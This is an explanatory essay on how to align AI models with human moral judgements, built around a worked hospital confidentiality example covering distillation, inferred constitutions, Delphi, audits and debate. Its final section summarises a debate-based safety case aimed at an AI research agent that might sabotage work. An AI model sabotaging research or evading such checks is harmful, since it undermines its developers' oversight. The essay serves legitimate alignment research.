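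The same loss occurs in the doctor's case. One judge may favour warning the sister because the consent form allows it, and another because screening could catch the cancer. An answerer trained on final verdicts is given only "warn her" in both cases. In amplification, the records include the subquestions that would distinguish the two judges, but only H′ learns from them.

A designer could train the answerer to produce the judges' reasons along with their verdicts. That would supply more information, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. Most participants in the trolley study denied that ChatGPT's advice had affected them, although it had. A model can also learn to write the reasons a judge would give while reaching its verdict in some other way.

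### Two principles that fit the same verdicts

Missing reasons matter most when several principles would explain the same verdicts. Suppose a clinic tests for a range of inherited diseases, and its judges have decided 200 cases in which a patient wants to keep the result from a relative. Two principles might explain what they did:

- Warn the relative if something can be done about the disease.
- Warn the relative if the relative would want to know.

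At this clinic the two nearly always agree, because people mostly want to hear about diseases they can do something about. The figures in the table are invented.

| Something can be done | Relative would want to know | Cases | Judges said to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 120 | 120 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| No | No | 72 | 0 |

Each principle matches the judges' verdicts in 196 of the 200 cases. Both imply that the doctor should warn the sister, assuming she would want to know.

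The hospital then uses the trained model in a new clinic for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that no treatment can prevent. Suppose that in 60 of the first 100 cases the relative would want to know, perhaps because they are deciding whether to have children. Under the treatment principle the hospital would warn none of the 100 relatives, while under the other principle it would warn those 60. If the judges would side with the relatives' wishes, a model that learned the treatment principle will be wrong in those 60 cases, even though it matched 98% of the verdicts in training.

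More verdicts from the old clinic would be an inefficient way to find out which principle the model should learn, because the two principles lead to different verdicts in only 4% of its cases, and the judges split evenly on those. Fifty verdicts on Huntington's disease would be more informative than another thousand from the clinic. But the designer would know to ask for them only after suspecting that the two principles can conflict. The model may also have learned neither principle. If most of the treatable diseases in the training cases were cancers, "warn relatives about cancer" could fit the verdicts almost as well.

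### Copying a copy ten times

Amplification repeats the distillation step in every round, so small copying errors can build up. Suppose the new model gives the same verdict as the assisted human on 97% of questions in each round. If the errors are independent and a later error never cancels an earlier one, about 74% of verdicts (0.97¹⁰) will be free of copying errors after ten rounds. To keep that figure at 97%, the model would have to match the assisted human on about 99.7% of questions in each round.

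Agreement after ten rounds depends on whether the model gets the same questions wrong each time. If it fails on the same 3% in every round, agreement stays at 97%. If each round spoils a fresh 3% of the questions, agreement falls to 70%. If the errors are independent, agreement falls to about 74%, or about 77% on yes-or-no questions, where a second mistake turns a wrong verdict back into the right one.

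Defenders of amplification can reply that each round consults the human again, so the new model is not simply a copy of the previous one. It imitates a person who has worked through the question with the old model's help and who can overrule bad advice. If the old model gives the sister's chance of carrying the mutation as 5% instead of 50%, a doctor may well notice the error.

The value of this reply depends on how many inherited errors the human corrects. If a share *e* of the verdicts is wrong and the human corrects a share *c* of those, a share (1 − *c*)*e* remains wrong. The next distillation then makes 3% of the correct verdicts wrong. Starting with no errors, ten rounds give these results.

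| Share of inherited errors the human corrects in each round | Agreement after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 94% |
| All | 97% |

Correcting even half of the errors stops most of the decline. The 3% error from the last distillation always remains, because no human reviews the final model's answers in a later round.

However, the human can't correct an error they share. A doctor with a strong reflex about confidentiality will overrule a bad estimate of the sister's risk but accept a subanswer that exaggerates the importance of secrecy. The first row of the table applies to that kind of error. H′, which handles most of the questions, can correct only the kinds of mistake it has learned from the human to notice.

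Consulting the human again can even hide drift in the human's own judgement, because the 97% figure measures each model's agreement with what the human currently thinks. If months of reading the model's answers gradually change the doctor's views on secrecy, the model's verdicts will change with them and agreement will stay high. Detecting this drift requires asking people who haven't been part of the loop, or comparing the doctor's verdicts with much older ones.

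### Inferring principles from choices

A hospital that can't inspect every verdict may want a short list of the principles behind them, which AI developers call a constitution. In constitutional AI, people write the principles first and a language model uses them to judge answers during training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process and derives the principles from the judgements.

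Their data consist of pairs of texts, each with a record of which one somebody preferred. For the hospital, a pair could be Alice's answer and Bob's answer, with the judge's choice. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar proposals together.
3. It keeps one proposal from each group, chosen at random.
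4. A language model works out which text each remaining principle would favour in every pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that hurt the predictions or apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by their correct predictions minus their incorrect ones and keeps the best few.

Findeis and colleagues tested the resulting constitution by giving it to a language model and checking whether the model could reproduce the original choices. They first used artificial data with known rules, such as an imaginary annotator's preference for cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. From 30 pairs, the procedure often produced principles close to the real ones.

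They then drew two sets of 65 from 648 human comparisons of chatbot answers, one for finding principles and the other for testing them. GPT-4o matched the human choices about as often without a constitution as with one, because its default choices already fit most of the annotators' preferences. So the team reversed every choice. GPT-4o alone matched 27% of the reversed choices, but with a constitution inferred from them it matched 66%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

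If a constitution helps a language model reproduce the hospital's verdicts, the model's accuracy may still come mostly from its own moral opinions, which many of the judges probably share. The designer should first check how well the model predicts the verdicts without a constitution.

The procedure can also uncover unintended habits. In one of the datasets, a principle favouring numbered lists matched 73% of the choices it applied to. If the hospital's list included "side with whoever is in the consulting room", the designer would have found a bias to remove, however accurately it predicted the verdicts. Findeis and colleagues also inferred separate constitutions for two users from only 9 and 12 choices. Each helped predict its own user's choices but not the other's, although there were too few choices to test the constitutions on new ones. A hospital whose judges disagree could likewise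 infer a separate list for each group of judges, instead of a single list that doesn't describe any group.

Choices alone can still suggest the wrong reason, as with the flurk. Bell and colleagues therefore infer principles from the notes in which annotators explained their choices. They add principles from a survey that asked people what rules AI should follow in general, because choices reveal little about behaviour that never comes up. If no debater proposes telling the patient's employer about the mutation, for example, no verdict will support a rule against it. Participants overwhelmingly preferred the combined constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for widespread use. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard benchmarks, though the one trained on the combined version put more emphasis on ethics and safety.

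### From a list to a decision

Even a good list doesn't determine a verdict when its principles conflict. Suppose the hospital's constitution has three principles: keep confidences, prevent serious harm, and let people make decisions about their own health. In the sister's case, the first favours silence and the other two favour a warning. If the majority of principles decides, the doctor warns her. If the principle that matched the most past verdicts takes priority, and that principle is keeping confidences, the doctor stays silent. A language model that reads the list will resolve the conflict in a way the list doesn't specify.

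Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters, using three sets of human choices between chatbot answers and six combinations of language models. A language model that read the whole constitution chose the same answer as a simple majority vote of the constitution's principles only 73% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The wording of the principles was also ambiguous. Two different language models agreed 73% of the time on which answer a given principle favoured, compared with 81% when the same model judged twice.

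The constitutions also explained only some of the choices. On new pairs, the language model with a constitution matched 64.5% of human choices, and the majority vote matched 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting others after seeing where they failed. The two ways of deciding then agreed 78% of the time and were almost equally accurate, at 65.5% for the language model and 64.6% for the majority vote. More than a third of the choices remained unexplained, perhaps partly because people choose inconsistently. The hospital would have to publish both its principles and its method of resolving conflicts between them, since a different method amounts to a different policy.

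### Asking people which values are wiser

A designer can also ask people for their values directly instead of working backwards from verdicts. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) do this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* with a method called moral graph elicitation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. When you pick a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation is one of your values, while needing it to be open is only a means to an end.

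The method starts from a specific question, such as what an AI should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in that situation. Someone might begin with a slogan like "pro-choice", and the chatbot tries to find the concern behind it, such as helping the girl choose without imposing an agenda on her. The interview produces a values card, a short description of what to pay attention to. Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation. The moral graph records these comparisons as links, each running from one value to another that participants consider wiser.

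In the doctor's case, one card might be about being someone patients can tell anything, and another about helping the patient find the courage to tell her sister. If most participants consider the second wiser, a model guided by the graph would first suggest another conversation with the patient. A vote between warning the sister and staying silent doesn't include that option.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, even though no one had identified experts beforehand. On the abortion question, these included values from women who had sought advice about an abortion.

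These results concern how people felt about the process. They don't show that people would keep the values at the top after hearing the best case against them, since participants compared the cards without a debate. Pairwise comparisons can also run in a circle. If a majority considers the second card wiser than the first, a third wiser than the second, and the first wiser than the third, no value is wisest. The team left training a model on the graph for future work, so nobody knows how faithfully a model would follow it.

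### Reading principles off a trained model

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. Most of these judgements came from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They were direct answers, made without debate or decomposition, so Delphi tests only distillation.

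Delphi copied such judgements well, matching the crowdworkers on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 given no examples. It could also respond to small changes in a situation. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. With only 0.1% of the training examples it reached 86.9%, so most of what it needed was probably present in the language model it started from, which its developers had already trained on common-sense questions. When verdicts fit more than one principle, as they did in the clinic, that earlier training may determine which one the model learns.

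In 1951, John Rawls proposed collecting many people's judgements about cases and looking for patterns in them. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a version of this procedure. They acknowledge that it is only half of reflective equilibrium, since nothing corrects the judgements themselves. Delphi reproduced some of the crowdworkers' prejudices. When a public demonstration opened in October 2021, users quickly posted examples of its mistakes, and the team released updates to block racist and sexist verdicts.

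Nobody had given Delphi any general principles, so Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to find out which ones it had learned. They adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use on people and typed the items into the public demonstration. Its answers ranked personal autonomy above religious and communal concerns, and care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. It agreed with every item that treated all people's welfare as equally important, and with none that justified harming someone for a greater good. The first two results resemble the known views of younger Americans, roughly as the team expected given who had labelled the data.

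There are reasons to doubt this profile. In early tests of one questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement and its reworded versions, but rejected almost every direct negation. Taken at face value, these answers would mean that it endorsed all the moral outlooks in the questionnaire equally. Fraser and colleagues could distinguish its support for each outlook only by adding mild disagreements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", and counting how often Delphi rejected them. Delphi also gave more definite answers about doing something than about refraining from it, even when the two descriptions tested the same belief. Because the team could use Delphi only through the demonstration, they couldn't tell which answers came from the training data and which from the later updates.

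Some verdicts that seem to reveal a principle are compatible with several. Delphi's developers reported that it rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser and colleagues point out that this can't show whether Delphi is utilitarian, because someone who thinks both acts are wrong would also say that killing four people is worse. Similarly, "Never cause harm for a greater good" fits Delphi's questionnaire answers but not its verdict that killing a bear to save a child is acceptable. A more accurate principle might apply only to harming humans, and another verdict might require a further exception.

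Even an accurate list of Delphi's principles wouldn't justify them. As Fraser and colleagues summarise their criticism, Talat and colleagues object that an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority view, which doesn't make it correct. They also argue that a machine, unlike a doctor, can't be held responsible for its verdicts.

### When a principle fits but does not drive the model

Findeis and colleagues say that their method can't show that annotators used the principles it finds, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. Some of their constitutions included a preference for wordy or redundant answers, which the annotators probably didn't follow consciously. Length itself may have swayed them, or longer answers may have tended to contain something else they liked.

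The same uncertainty applies to a model trained on the hospital's verdicts. An auditor could write down the principle "warn the relative if something can be done about the disease" and find that it matches 98% of the model's answers. The model's answers might still depend on whether the relative would want to know. If the hospital then decides that treatment shouldn't matter and deletes that principle from its list, the model will keep giving the same verdicts, because it never used the list.

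A better test changes one feature of a case at a time. The auditor can give the model the sister's case again with an untreatable disease, while stating that she would still want to know. If the verdict changes from warning her to silence, it probably depends on treatability. If it doesn't change, the auditor can restore the treatment and state that she would rather not know. The three cases about the bear work the same way. This test needs many cases, since a model may use one feature for cancer and another for Huntington's disease. The test can also check only the features that the auditor thinks to vary.

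Kostolansky and Manyika, in *Iterative Interactive Inverse Constitutional AI*, test a principle by adding it to a model's prompt and measuring how much this increases the preferred answer's probability minus the rejected answer's. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer, "warn her", a probability of 0.3 and the rejected answer, "stay silent", 0.5. If adding a principle changes these to 0.45 and 0.35, the difference goes from −0.2 to +0.1 and the principle scores 0.3. This shows that the principle can influence the model, but not that the model relied on anything like it before it was added. The method also sometimes found principles that fitted only a single prompt.

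Another approach builds the written description into the model that predicts people's choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) represents preferences along a set of dimensions, each labelled in ordinary language, so people can read what the model has inferred about them and correct it in words. For example, if the model inferred that the doctor cares mainly about treatment, the doctor could reply that the relative's wishes matter more, and the model would use that correction in its next prediction. In an experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 participants, the model predicted choices significantly better when restricted to these labelled dimensions than when restricted to random ones. Across that experiment and a similar one about films, verbal corrections sometimes made the predictions more accurate and consistently made people more willing to endorse the description.

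Here the description affects the verdicts, though a label can still be misleading. A dimension called "respect for privacy" might also respond to how frightened the patient seems, and a doctor who approved the label would also be approving that response.

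## Checking whether people still endorse the result

The hospital now has a trained model and perhaps a list of the model's principles. It wants to know whether the model has drifted, meaning that its verdicts have moved away from what people would endorse on reflection. The hospital still has no set of correct verdicts to compare them with. Irving and Askell point out that anyone who had such a set could train a model on it directly and skip the debates.

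Irving told the Future of Life Institute that a test of debate on moral questions still needs some source of truth. He suggested using questions where people are sure about one part of the answer, or questions on which experts already agree.

### Testing the part that people are sure about

Hiring is Irving's example of a partly known answer. Perhaps nobody knows whether an applicant deserves an interview, but most people are sure that the answer shouldn't depend on whether the name sounds black or white. If changing the name changes the answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, even if nobody can say which.

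The example comes from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They sent around 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers, each with a randomly assigned white-sounding or black-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a white name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a black name about 15.

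Random assignment made the two groups of résumés alike on average in everything except the names, so the names must explain the gap, which was about the same across occupations and industries. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers used the names to guess social class. The experiment couldn't show whether employers were prejudiced or believed that race was a sign of lower productivity.

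Employers who described themselves as an "Equal Opportunity Employer" in the advertisement discriminated as much as the rest, so a hospital shouldn't treat a principle of impartiality on the model's list as evidence that the model is impartial. An applicant's name also affected how much their qualifications counted. J-PAL, a research centre that studies poverty, reports that better résumés received 30% more callbacks than weaker ones when the name sounded white, but not significantly more when it sounded black.

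So the auditor should change relevant facts as well as irrelevant ones. Suppose the auditor raises the sister's chance of carrying the mutation from 5% to 50%. If the model then decides to warn her only when she, rather than the patient, is in the consulting room, it gives her risk less weight when she is absent.

Models are easier to test this way than employers, because a model can judge each version of a résumé separately, while an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. For human judges, Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to the hiring decision, to see whether an argument based on the name puts judges off because it sounds racist. But human judges are harder to test because, unlike the employers in the original study, judges in an experiment would know they were being watched.

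The change also has to be morally irrelevant, which is harder to judge in medicine than in hiring. If only one of the two women is the doctor's patient, many people would say the doctor owes her more, and swapping the women changes which one is owed more. A fairer test would make both women the doctor's patients and change only which of them came in that day.

### Making an expert argue the false side

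In Irving's other test, researchers find two experts who agree on an answer and toss a coin. The loser of the toss can win the debate only by arguing for something both experts think is false. If judges keep choosing the liar, the debate is leading them away from the best available answer.

Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about whether P and BPP, two classes of problems in theoretical computer science, are probably equal. A layperson who sat in misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater. Two debates among colleagues are weak evidence of how often judges are right, but the first revealed a fault in the format.

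Good moral questions for this test are hard to find. Almost everyone agrees that the doctor shouldn't tell the patient's employer about the mutation, so the honest side would win that debate however badly it argued. In the sister's case both sides are plausible, but experts don't agree on which is false. The most useful questions are probably ones that specialists have settled and other people haven't considered. Suppose geneticists agree that doctors shouldn't test a healthy child for Huntington's disease at the parents' request, because the child may grow up preferring not to know. Many judges would have no firm view on that question, and an expert could make a strong case for the parents.

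Experts can also agree on something wrong. If an earlier generation of doctors agreed that patients were better off not hearing a bad diagnosis, a test based on their agreement would have labeled the argument for telling patients as the lie. Experts, like other human debaters, may also be bad at lying, though Irving and Askell think those in law, politics and philosophy may be exceptions.

### An audit for the hospital

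The hospital could combine these two tests with four others. The table shows the kind of drift each test could reveal and the kind it would probably miss.

| Check | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change an irrelevant detail | A bias that people already reject, such as favouring whoever came in that day | A mistake that affects both versions equally |
| Make an expert argue the false side | Judges whom a skilful liar can fool | A mistake that the experts share |
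| Reverse the order | Verdicts that depend on who spoke first or which case came first | A reflex that gives the same verdict in either order |
| Bring in fresh judges | Changes in the original judges' views after months of working with the model | A reflex that old and new judges share |
| Record the judge's view after each statement | Verdicts that one more statement would reverse | A mistaken view that settles early |
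| Ask people later about the principle and its consequences | A principle that fits past verdicts but has results people reject | Consequences that nobody thought to ask about |

The first check can also cover debaters' writing style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the instructions to an AI debater fix the evidence, citations, stance and conclusion of each turn, and a separate plan controls the style. If changing only the style plan changes the judge's verdict, the style is the likely cause.

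*AI safety via debate* suggests reversing the order by holding two debates on the same question, so that each system speaks first once, and asking the judge who did better overall. This doubles the judge's reading. An auditor who only wants to measure the effect of speaking order can instead give each version to different judges. The auditor should also vary the order of the cases, since case order swayed even specialists in ethics.

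Fresh judges are useful only if the auditor can tell drift from ordinary disagreement. The auditor can test for drift by giving both groups some cases that the original judges decided before they worked with the model. If the original judges now contradict their earlier verdicts while the fresh judges agree with those verdicts, working with the model has probably changed the original judges. That change could be an improvement, since they have heard hundreds of debates and the fresh judges have heard none. The two groups should argue about the cases where they differ before the hospital decides which verdicts to keep.

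Irving and colleagues propose recording the judge's opinion after different statements to see whether a debate converges. By the last statement, more argument should no longer change the judge's mind. If every statement still swings the judge to the other side, the method isn't working. Suppose two doctors hear the same five statements, three from Alice and two from Bob, and say after each one how sure they are that the doctor should warn the sister.

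| | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 80% | 30% | 75% | 35% | 70% |
| Second doctor | 80% | 55% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

Both doctors vote for Alice, so their verdicts would look identical in the training data. But the first doctor would probably have voted for Bob if Bob had spoken once more, while the second doctor's view had almost stopped changing. The hospital could exclude verdicts like the first doctor's from the training data, or let those debates run longer.

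Asking judges for an opinion after every statement may make them stick to what they have already said. The auditor should therefore compare these judges with others who give an opinion only at the end.

### Counting changed verdicts

Suppose the hospital gives the model 200 cases, each in two versions that differ only in which woman came in that day. The verdict changes in 18 of them, a rate of 9%. The cases are a sample, so the rate across all such cases could be somewhat higher or lower. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

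0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 200) ≈ 0.09 ± 0.04,

or roughly 5% to 13%.

If the hospital decided beforehand to tolerate a rate of up to 10%, the model hasn't clearly passed, because 13% is still plausible. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points on either side would take about 790 pairs. Even if no verdicts changed in 200 pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

The direction of the changes matters too. If 16 of the 18 favour whoever came in, the model is almost certainly biased towards that person. An unbiased model would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 760 audits. A nine-nine split would suggest that the model is erratic in close cases.

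Human judges need a further comparison because people sometimes judge the same case differently the second time they see it. Suppose the hospital shows judges another 200 cases twice in identical form, and 12 verdicts (6%) change. If 18 verdicts (9%) changed on the altered pairs, the difference is three percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to 8, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the judges were biased or merely inconsistent.

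Each pair whose verdict changed contains at least one wrong verdict, so a 9% rate means at least 18 of the 400 verdicts are wrong. The verdicts in each of the other 182 pairs could be both right or both wrong, so the rate also doesn't mean the model is right 91% of the time.

### Passing without endorsement

A model that answers "stay silent" to every question would get perfect scores on three of the six checks, because its verdict never changes when a different woman comes in, when the debaters swap places, or when somebody adds another argument.

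The hospital would notice a model that crude, but a model that has absorbed the doctor's reflex about confidentiality could also do well on those three checks, because they measure consistency and a model can be consistently wrong. The expert test might expose the problem if the hospital includes a case where experts agree that a doctor must break confidentiality, such as the patient who plans to poison a coworker. But the model could make an exception for poisoning threats and still give confidentiality too much weight everywhere else. Fresh judges might object to that, unless they have the same reflex.

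Asking people about the principle itself comes closest to testing endorsement. Suppose 80 of 100 people accept that a doctor may break a confidence when silence would expose an identifiable person to serious and preventable harm. The auditor then describes a woman who tells her doctor that she is about to leave her husband. The doctor knows the husband and fears that the shock will drive him to suicide unless someone prepares him. He is identifiable, the harm is serious, and a warning might prevent it, so the principle allows the doctor to tell him. If only 45 of the 80 still accept the principle as worded, the hospital should ask the other 35 whether they would drop it or add an exception. It should then test any new wording on further cases.

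The result depends on which consequences people see. Anyone who wants the principle to pass can choose ones that are easy to accept, so the hospital could have one debater search for the most awkward consequence and let the other reply. It should ask people again some months later, because most of the AI's effect on attitudes in the persuasion experiments disappeared within ten months.

People may keep saying "yes" to a principle for different reasons. They may have thought about it and accepted it, got used to it because the hospital has been following it all year, or never met the case that would have changed their minds. Ruling out either of the last two explanations gives the hospital better evidence that people endorse the principle, but no pass mark would make that evidence proof.

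An audit's conclusions are more reliable when it compares two options. Irving and Askell doubt that an experiment can show that a form of debate will reliably find the truth once AI is much more advanced, but they think a finding that one form is better than another is more likely to remain true. If one version of the model changes its verdict in 9% of the pairs and another in 2%, the hospital has a reason to prefer the second, provided it does at least as well on the other checks. Irving and Askell also expect failures to be more believable than successes, since a method that already fails on today's simple tasks is unlikely to work on harder ones.

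### Questions that should stay open

For some questions, any firm verdict would be a mistake. Irving and Askell describe giving up as their "most powerful intervention". They mean recognising that people can't answer a certain kind of question and preventing AI from pretending to answer it.

Debate needs a special rule for questions nobody can answer, because a debater who always has to defend an answer will defend one even then. *AI safety via debate* says the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with any confidence. To beat her, Bob must find an advantage of Bali that the traveller can compare with every advantage of Alaska.

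The paper also gives a more precise example from board games. Suppose a debate can last at most 100 moves, and Alice says that a certain game can't be settled in that time. The two systems then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim, and otherwise her admission of ignorance stands.

In the doctor's case, Alice might say that the judge can't settle whether preventing a cancer matters more than keeping the promise. Bob could refute this by finding something that makes the comparison unnecessary, such as a note showing that the patient later released the doctor from the promise. If he finds nothing, "this is still open" wins, and the training data record the question as undecided.

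It's hard to decide how easily a debater should be able to win by pleading ignorance. If it's too easy, debaters will do it for every question, since nobody can be completely certain about anything, and debate becomes useless. If it's too hard, they will give confident answers to questions they should leave open. Irving and colleagues point out that only the first problem is easy to see. A designer will notice if Alice keeps pleading ignorance, but may not notice when she should have done so and instead gave a confident answer that Bob failed to overturn.

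The hospital could look for the second problem by planting test cases. Suppose it mixes 100 cases that almost all judges decide the same way with 100 on which careful judges split evenly. If the model leaves open 5 of the first group and 30 of the second, it gives firm verdicts on 70 cases that divide the people it learned from. Some of those verdicts may still be right, since half the judges in a divided case could be mistaken, but the hospital would know which verdicts to examine first.

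Leaving questions open also protects against value lock-in, which means fixing today's values so firmly that people can't revise them later. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he wouldn't trust a process of reflection that concluded we should lock in our values now because they are great. He hopes debate can instead conclude that a question is too dangerous to decide yet. His caution makes sense because lock-in, unlike most mistakes, takes away people's ability to notice and correct the error.

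A hospital could lock in its values without deciding to. New doctors learn from the model's advice, some of them become judges, and their verdicts train the next model. After twenty years, the audit would show excellent agreement between the model and its judges, but nobody would be left who had learned medicine without the model. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep its early verdicts and the reasons for them, and keep recruiting judges from places that don't use the model.

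### Is it safe to wait?

Leaving a question open only helps if waiting does little harm. Irving believes it is safe to be slow about certain ethical decisions and about the direction civilisation should take, and he called this a very strong assumption about the world. He expects people to deal with urgent dangers first and take their time over the rest.

The doctor's case shows that the length of the delay matters. Suppose an unscreened carrier has a 2% chance each year of developing a tumour that screening would have caught in time. The sister has a 50% chance of being a carrier, so waiting a year exposes her to a 1% risk, and waiting a week to a risk of about 1 in 5,000. A week is enough for another conversation with the patient or an ethics committee meeting. Since the doctor can still disclose later but can't take back a disclosure, a short delay seems clearly worthwhile. But if the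 committee keeps postponing its decision for ten years, the risk grows to about 9%, and the doctor has in effect chosen silence without anyone defending that choice.

The same problem arises on a larger scale. People who put off deciding whether farming animals is wrong usually keep farming them. Irving and Askell defend inaction as "hopefully safe" partly because it matches a world without any powerful AI. That comparison fails if one developer waits while others build powerful AI. Irving's interviewer made a similar point, that delay works only if people coordinate and have no incentive to act on their own judgment, and Irving agreed.

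Dai is more pessimistic in *Wei Dai's Shortform*. He thinks people working on AI safety were clearly mistaken to pay so little attention to the possibility that nobody can solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. He thinks some risks other than an AI takeover will probably also remain unsolved without a pause, perhaps of several decades. One example he gives is the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding consciousness, a notoriously hard philosophical problem.

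Dai and Irving agree that hard moral questions need a lot of time, but they differ over whether people will have that time while AI development continues. If some AI systems turn out to be able to suffer, and a company runs millions of copies of one while philosophers study the question, the delay doesn't help those copies. Irving's assumption seems reasonable for questions about things that don't change while people think, but weak for questions about things that AI companies are already building or changing. A designer who lets a model answer "this is still open" should also specify what happens in the meantime, and ask people whether they endorse that.

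### A safety case that leaves values out

The most detailed plan for showing that a debate-trained system is safe avoids moral questions. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where the main worry is that the agent might sabotage the work. They limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude any that involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias on the remaining questions.

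Many of those questions still have no known correct answers to check against, so the sketch uses an indirect argument. The developer has to show that debate gives roughly the same answers simulated human judges would give after going through the whole tree of possible arguments, and that those answers are mostly true.

The second claim depends on the human judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they worry about systematic ones. When researchers have no known answer to compare with the verdicts of trial debates, they suggest checking whether the verdicts look roughly reasonable and whether the judges show known biases. They admit that there may also be unknown biases, and that it is unclear how much systematic error is acceptable. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the whole argument, even with moral questions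 left out.

They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. This would be risky in the doctor's case. Alice could block the question of how much the promise matters by arguing that doctors have a reflex about promises. She might be right about the reflex, but the promise is Bob's best argument, and the debate can't settle the sister's case without it. Someone would have to decide whether the doctor's feeling about promises is a bias, which is much of what the debate is about.

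The plan also calls for continuing to train the system while people use it. This suits a setting where a few bad decisions do little damage, because the developer can correct the system before the mistakes add up. A hospital might accept that reasoning for its cases as a whole, but a patient whose secret gets out may not accept it.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more generally, because developers tend to justify a finished system just before deploying it. Industries with long experience of dangerous equipment use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies only partly to the sketch, which covers training and continues into deployment, but it applies fully to a hospital that first audits its model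 after finishing it. By then the hospital can only accept the model, reject it or start retraining. If it had tried the paired cases on its candidate judges at the beginning, it could have chosen different judges.
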